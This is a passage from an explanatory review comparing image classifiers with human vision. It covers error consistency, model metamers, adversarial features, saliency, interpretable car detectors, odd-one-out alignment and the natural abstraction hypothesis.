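Of the 52 models compared in 2021, CLIP made the most human-like errors. Better labels don't seem to be the reason, since a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with labels supplied by CLIP made errors that were no more human-like. Training on a large collection of images is also not enough. EfficientNet-L2 was trained that way and was by far the most accurate model, but it had one of the lower kappas, partly because it got many pictures right that people got wrong.

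Geirhos and colleagues found that on five of the 17 sets, including sketches and silhouettes, people were more accurate than the models, and the more accurate models made errors more like people's. On the other twelve, many models matched or exceeded human accuracy, but the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like.

Wolff and colleagues reduced the gap between OpenCLIP and people from 0.15 to 0.06 by blurring the model's test pictures, without retraining it. They argue that people cannot use very fine detail in a picture shown for 200 milliseconds, so blurring gives the model roughly the information that people have. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on the benchmark, which may make the result look better than it is. But a filter based on older measurements of human sensitivity to contrast raised kappa almost as much, to 0.365. Blurring also lowered the model's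 accuracy to the human level, which by itself allows a higher kappa. Some of the apparent difference in strategy therefore comes from a difference in the information available to the model and to people.

Small differences between models mean little. Klein and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the 2021 results and found that every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours' in the ranking, though the gap between models and people was still clear. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer.

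More recent comparisons also find a gap for most models. In *LAION-C* (2025), the test with six artificial distortions, kappa between models and people ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, even though the best models matched or exceeded human accuracy. Xu, Dickens and colleagues grouped the distorted pictures from 2021 by how difficult people found them (*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, 2026). Image-text models made the most consistently human-like errors, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other. On moderately difficult pictures, however, several models came close to people on a different measure, how often two observers who are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

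The closest match so far between networks and people is on silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes that ten people had classified. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, but only four of these, all commercial multimodal models, were as consistent with people in their errors as people were with each other. The multimodal language model Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest error consistency with people. SigLIP, which did very well on visual anagrams, shared little of the human error pattern, so using overall shape does not guarantee human-like errors. With only 80 pictures, the estimates are uncertain, and they do not show how models compare with people on ordinary photographs with colours and backgrounds.

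### Pictures that are easy or impossible for every network

High agreement between networks may be due to the pictures rather than the networks. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained versions of ResNet-18 that differed in design, optimiser, starting weights and other respects. Kappa on ImageNet's validation photographs was about 0.7 whatever they changed.

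They then compared eleven very different models, including CLIP, a vision transformer and a BagNet. On 46.0% of the photographs, at least ten of the eleven were right, and on 11.5%, at least ten were wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% were much use for telling the models apart. When the team left out the other photographs, kappa between many pairs of models fell almost to zero.

This selection lowers agreement by itself. With only two networks, removing every picture that both got right or both got wrong would leave only disagreements. The effect is weaker with eleven networks, but the very low values still make their decisions look more independent than they are. The full set of photographs overstates their similarity, so both figures depend partly on the choice of pictures.

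Labelling errors add to the problem. If two networks both correctly identify a mislabelled sidewinder, kappa counts a shared error. Meding and colleagues thought label errors played only a minor part, but they relied on an early estimate of how common such errors are. Guo later found that most of the photographs missed by all 66 classifiers were mislabelled, which suggests a larger effect.

People can also often tell which photographs networks classify correctly. When shown one photograph that is easy for networks and one that is impossible for them, people picked the easy one 81% of the time. Networks and people may therefore agree about which pictures are unusual or cluttered but still use different cues to classify them.

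### Which object is the odd one out?

Error consistency can only be measured on tasks with right and wrong answers, and there is little to compare when a network makes few errors. The odd-one-out task avoids both problems. A person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others, leaving the two that seem most alike. For a network, researchers can calculate how similar its features are for each pair of pictures, then treat the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice.

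*Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes experiments with this task by Muttenthaler and colleagues, published in *Nature* in 2025. Given a tapir, a sheep and a birthday cake, people and networks both pick the cake. Given a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish, but most of the networks pick the cat. The researchers attribute the networks' choice to superficial features such as background colour and texture. For example, a network would pick the cat if its similarities were 0.6 for fox and starfish, 0.5 for fox and cat, and 0.4 for cat and starfish. The same network might still classify all three animals correctly, because its final layer needs only features that separate their classes, and these need not group the mammals together.

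A map of one network's features showed the same problem on a larger scale, with animals, food and furniture mixed together. Muttenthaler and colleagues reorganised such features in three steps.

1. They began with an image-text model, a version of SigLIP, and kept its weights fixed. On top they trained a small additional layer to reproduce human choices from THINGS, a collection of millions of odd-one-out judgements.
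2. THINGS covers only a few thousand images, too few to retrain a large network without damaging what it has already learned. The team therefore used the adapted model to make millions of similar choices about a million other images.
3. They trained other networks on these artificial judgements.

Afterwards, the networks agreed with people much more often, including on a new set of odd-one-out questions. They also tended to be less certain about the choices that took people longer. Lampinen and Greff report that the networks became more accurate when the type of image changed and better at learning a category from a single example.

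This is evidence that human-like similarities can make a network more robust, but some of the gain may come from SigLIP, a strong model that the other networks also learned from. Training them on SigLIP's choices without the human judgements would show how much. The method might also make fine-grained recognition worse. It moved the representations of a poodle and a golden retriever closer together and those of an owl and a truck further apart. This makes sense for broad categories, but a classifier needs features that distinguish similar objects, such as mopeds and motor scooters, if it has to tell them apart.

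Agreement with people also depends on the task. In Athreya and Malladi's tests of image encoders, CLIP best matched people's judgements of which object was the odd one out, while DINOv2 best matched their judgements of colours. Ten of 23 commercial multimodal models did better than every encoder on objects. None of the seven small open models did better than chance, although their encoders contain useful information about similarity. This resembles other failures in which a multimodal model's features contain information that is missing from its answers.

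### Images that only the network recognises

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and ResNet-50 reduces them to 2,048 features before its final layer. Many different pictures must therefore produce nearly the same features. This is useful if the pictures all show mopeds, because a classifier should ignore differences in position and lighting.

In 2023, Feather and colleagues investigated which pictures a network treats as equivalent. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the activity at a chosen layer matched that for a real photograph. They called the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different colours that look identical to people. The network gave the metamer the same label as the photograph, and the team then asked people what it showed.

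People could often recognise metamers matched at an early layer, but for most standard networks, those matched at a late layer looked to people like noise or meaningless patterns. The late layers evidently ignore differences that people need to recognise an object. Other networks also tended not to recognise these images, which means that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network. Training networks to resist small adversarial changes made their metamers easier for people to recognise, but did not remove the difference between people and networks.

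Metamers show that a network can respond to a picture as it would to a moped when nothing in the picture looks like one. Carter and colleagues' scattered pixels support a similar conclusion, but metamers reproduce nearly all the activity at a layer, not just a confident label. Metamers almost never occur outside an experiment, so they don't show how often a network will fail on photographs.

### Features that people cannot see

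A picture of a dog can be altered imperceptibly so that a network labels it "cat". Such a picture is called an adversarial example. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the alteration often adds a faint pattern that people miss but that helps predict the label "cat" in ordinary photographs, rather than exploiting a random flaw in the network. They tested this with a training experiment.

1. They altered each training picture slightly until a trained network gave it a different label.
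2. They saved the picture with the new label, so that a picture that looked like a dog was now labelled "cat".
3. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures, whose labels looked wrong to people.
4. They tested it on ordinary, unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new network classified ordinary pictures correctly far more often than it would have by guessing. In one version, all the pictures of a class received the same wrong label, such as "cat" for every dog. A network that learned from the visible objects would then have labeled ordinary dogs as cats and been wrong every time. The new network must have learned something from the faint patterns that also held for real cats.

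This could explain some of the agreement between networks. Networks trained on the same pictures can find the same predictive patterns, which people never notice. But it doesn't explain all adversarial examples. In a 2019 reply, Preetum Nakkiran altered pictures in ways that fooled a network, but a new network trained on the altered pictures learned nothing useful about ordinary ones. Some adversarial examples therefore reflect only flaws in a particular network.

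### Where networks look

Fel and colleagues (2022) compared the image regions that people had marked as most informative for recognising an object with the regions where a small change would most affect a network's score. They found a systematic trade-off across 84 ImageNet networks, according to a passage from the study quoted in AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* (2021, updated 2022). The regions that mattered most to a network's score tended to match people's choices less closely in more accurate networks.

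Fel and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty for using image regions that people did not use. This improved both accuracy and agreement with people, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

Later studies of errors found a related trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people. Wolff and colleagues calculated the best possible combinations of accuracy and error consistency (kappa) on their benchmark. The highest possible average kappa with people is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and the maximum approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%. A model that surpasses people must correctly classify some pictures that they get wrong, so this part of the trade-off is mathematical and isn't evidence about which regions the model uses. Fel and colleagues' measure has no such built-in limit, so their result is better evidence that accurate networks were using different cues from people.

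### Detectors for wheels and windows

Some of the features researchers find inside networks are easy to recognise. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues studied units and their connections in InceptionV1, an early network trained on ImageNet. In the passage that AI Impacts quotes, they describe curve detectors that combine into a circle detector, and a dog-head detector built from detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

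Their best-known example is a car detector, a unit that receives input from units that respond to windows, wheels and parts of a car's body. Its connections from the window detectors are strongest near the top of the region it covers, and those from the wheel detectors near the bottom, so it responds best when the wheels are below the windows, as on an upright car. A BagNet, by contrast, adds up evidence for wheels wherever they are. The car detector is evidence that an ordinary convolutional network can learn recognisable parts and something about their arrangement.

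This is compatible with the results on metamers. Olah and colleagues looked for units they could understand and traced a few in detail, while a metamer matches the activity of a whole layer, including activity no one has explained. A unit that responds to wheels in photographs may also respond to patterns that look nothing like a wheel. Olah and colleagues found units that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. A car detector might also have little influence on the final label, so Freiesleben asks whether removing a unit harms performance on tasks that need the concept.

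A wheel detector would be of little use in distinguishing bicycles from motorcycles, because both have two wheels. Researchers would have to find features that respond to pedals or engines, suppress them, and see whether the label changed while the tyres and frame stayed the same.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. It starts from the observation that most details of an object don't affect anything far away. Someone who knows that an object is a moped can predict roughly how fast it goes and what fuel it needs without knowing where its atoms are. The hypothesis has three parts: most physical systems have short summaries like this, these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday life, and many kinds of learning system will find approximately the same ones.

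Classifier errors seem to count against the third part. Networks and people have learned from many of the same kinds of object, yet networks group a starfish with a fox and recognise a moped in what looks like noise. Networks also agree less with each other when they train on different pictures, so their agreement is weaker support than it may seem. They may have converged on regularities of ImageNet rather than of the world.

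One defense of classifiers is that their task is much narrower than a person's. A classifier chooses among fixed labels for still photographs, and never needs to predict what a moped will do or what happens when its engine is removed. If the background is enough to separate the classes, training does little to make the classifier learn more. On this view, models trained on broader data should become more human-like, and the results for CLIP and the best multimodal models give this some support. The labels a network outputs may also be a poor guide to what it has learned. The networks retrained on Waterbirds already had useful features for the birds before retraining, although their original predictions followed the background.

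The reply has a weakness, because any error could be blamed on narrow training. To test the hypothesis, its supporters would have to say in advance how broad the training must be and which errors should then disappear. EfficientNet-L2 was trained on hundreds of millions of extra images and still made errors quite unlike those of people. But it was still trained to predict ImageNet labels, so its errors do not show whether a broader task would have helped.

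### Not human and not robust

A feature can be reliable or unreliable whether or not people use it. The table gives invented examples, and "robust" means that the feature still predicts the class when the setting and appearance change.

| | Robust | Not robust |
|---|---|---|
| People use it | Pedals as a sign of a bicycle | Snow as a sign of a polar bear |
| People do not use it | A fine feather pattern found in only one bird species | A trace left by the only camera that photographed one class |

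Ilyas and colleagues used "robust" in a narrower sense, for features that still predict the label after someone deliberately makes a tiny change to the picture. Their invisible patterns were not robust in this sense, but the experiment did not test whether they would still predict the label in a new place, with a new camera or in a new style. A network that used the feather pattern might recognise the species anywhere in the world and still be easy to fool with a few altered pixels.

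Resistance to tiny changes doesn't guarantee broader robustness either. Geirhos and colleagues tested ResNet-50s trained on adversarial examples. The stronger this training was, the worse the networks performed on random noise and other large distortions, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. Kappa with people was 0.240 for the most strongly trained network and 0.178 for a matching network without the training, but much of that difference could be noise, since another ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.208.

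OpenCLIP's results with blurred pictures suggest that features can also be robust even if people don't use them. Fine detail that people apparently could not use in 200 milliseconds helped the model classify sketches, noisy images and other altered pictures. Removing that detail made the model's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy.
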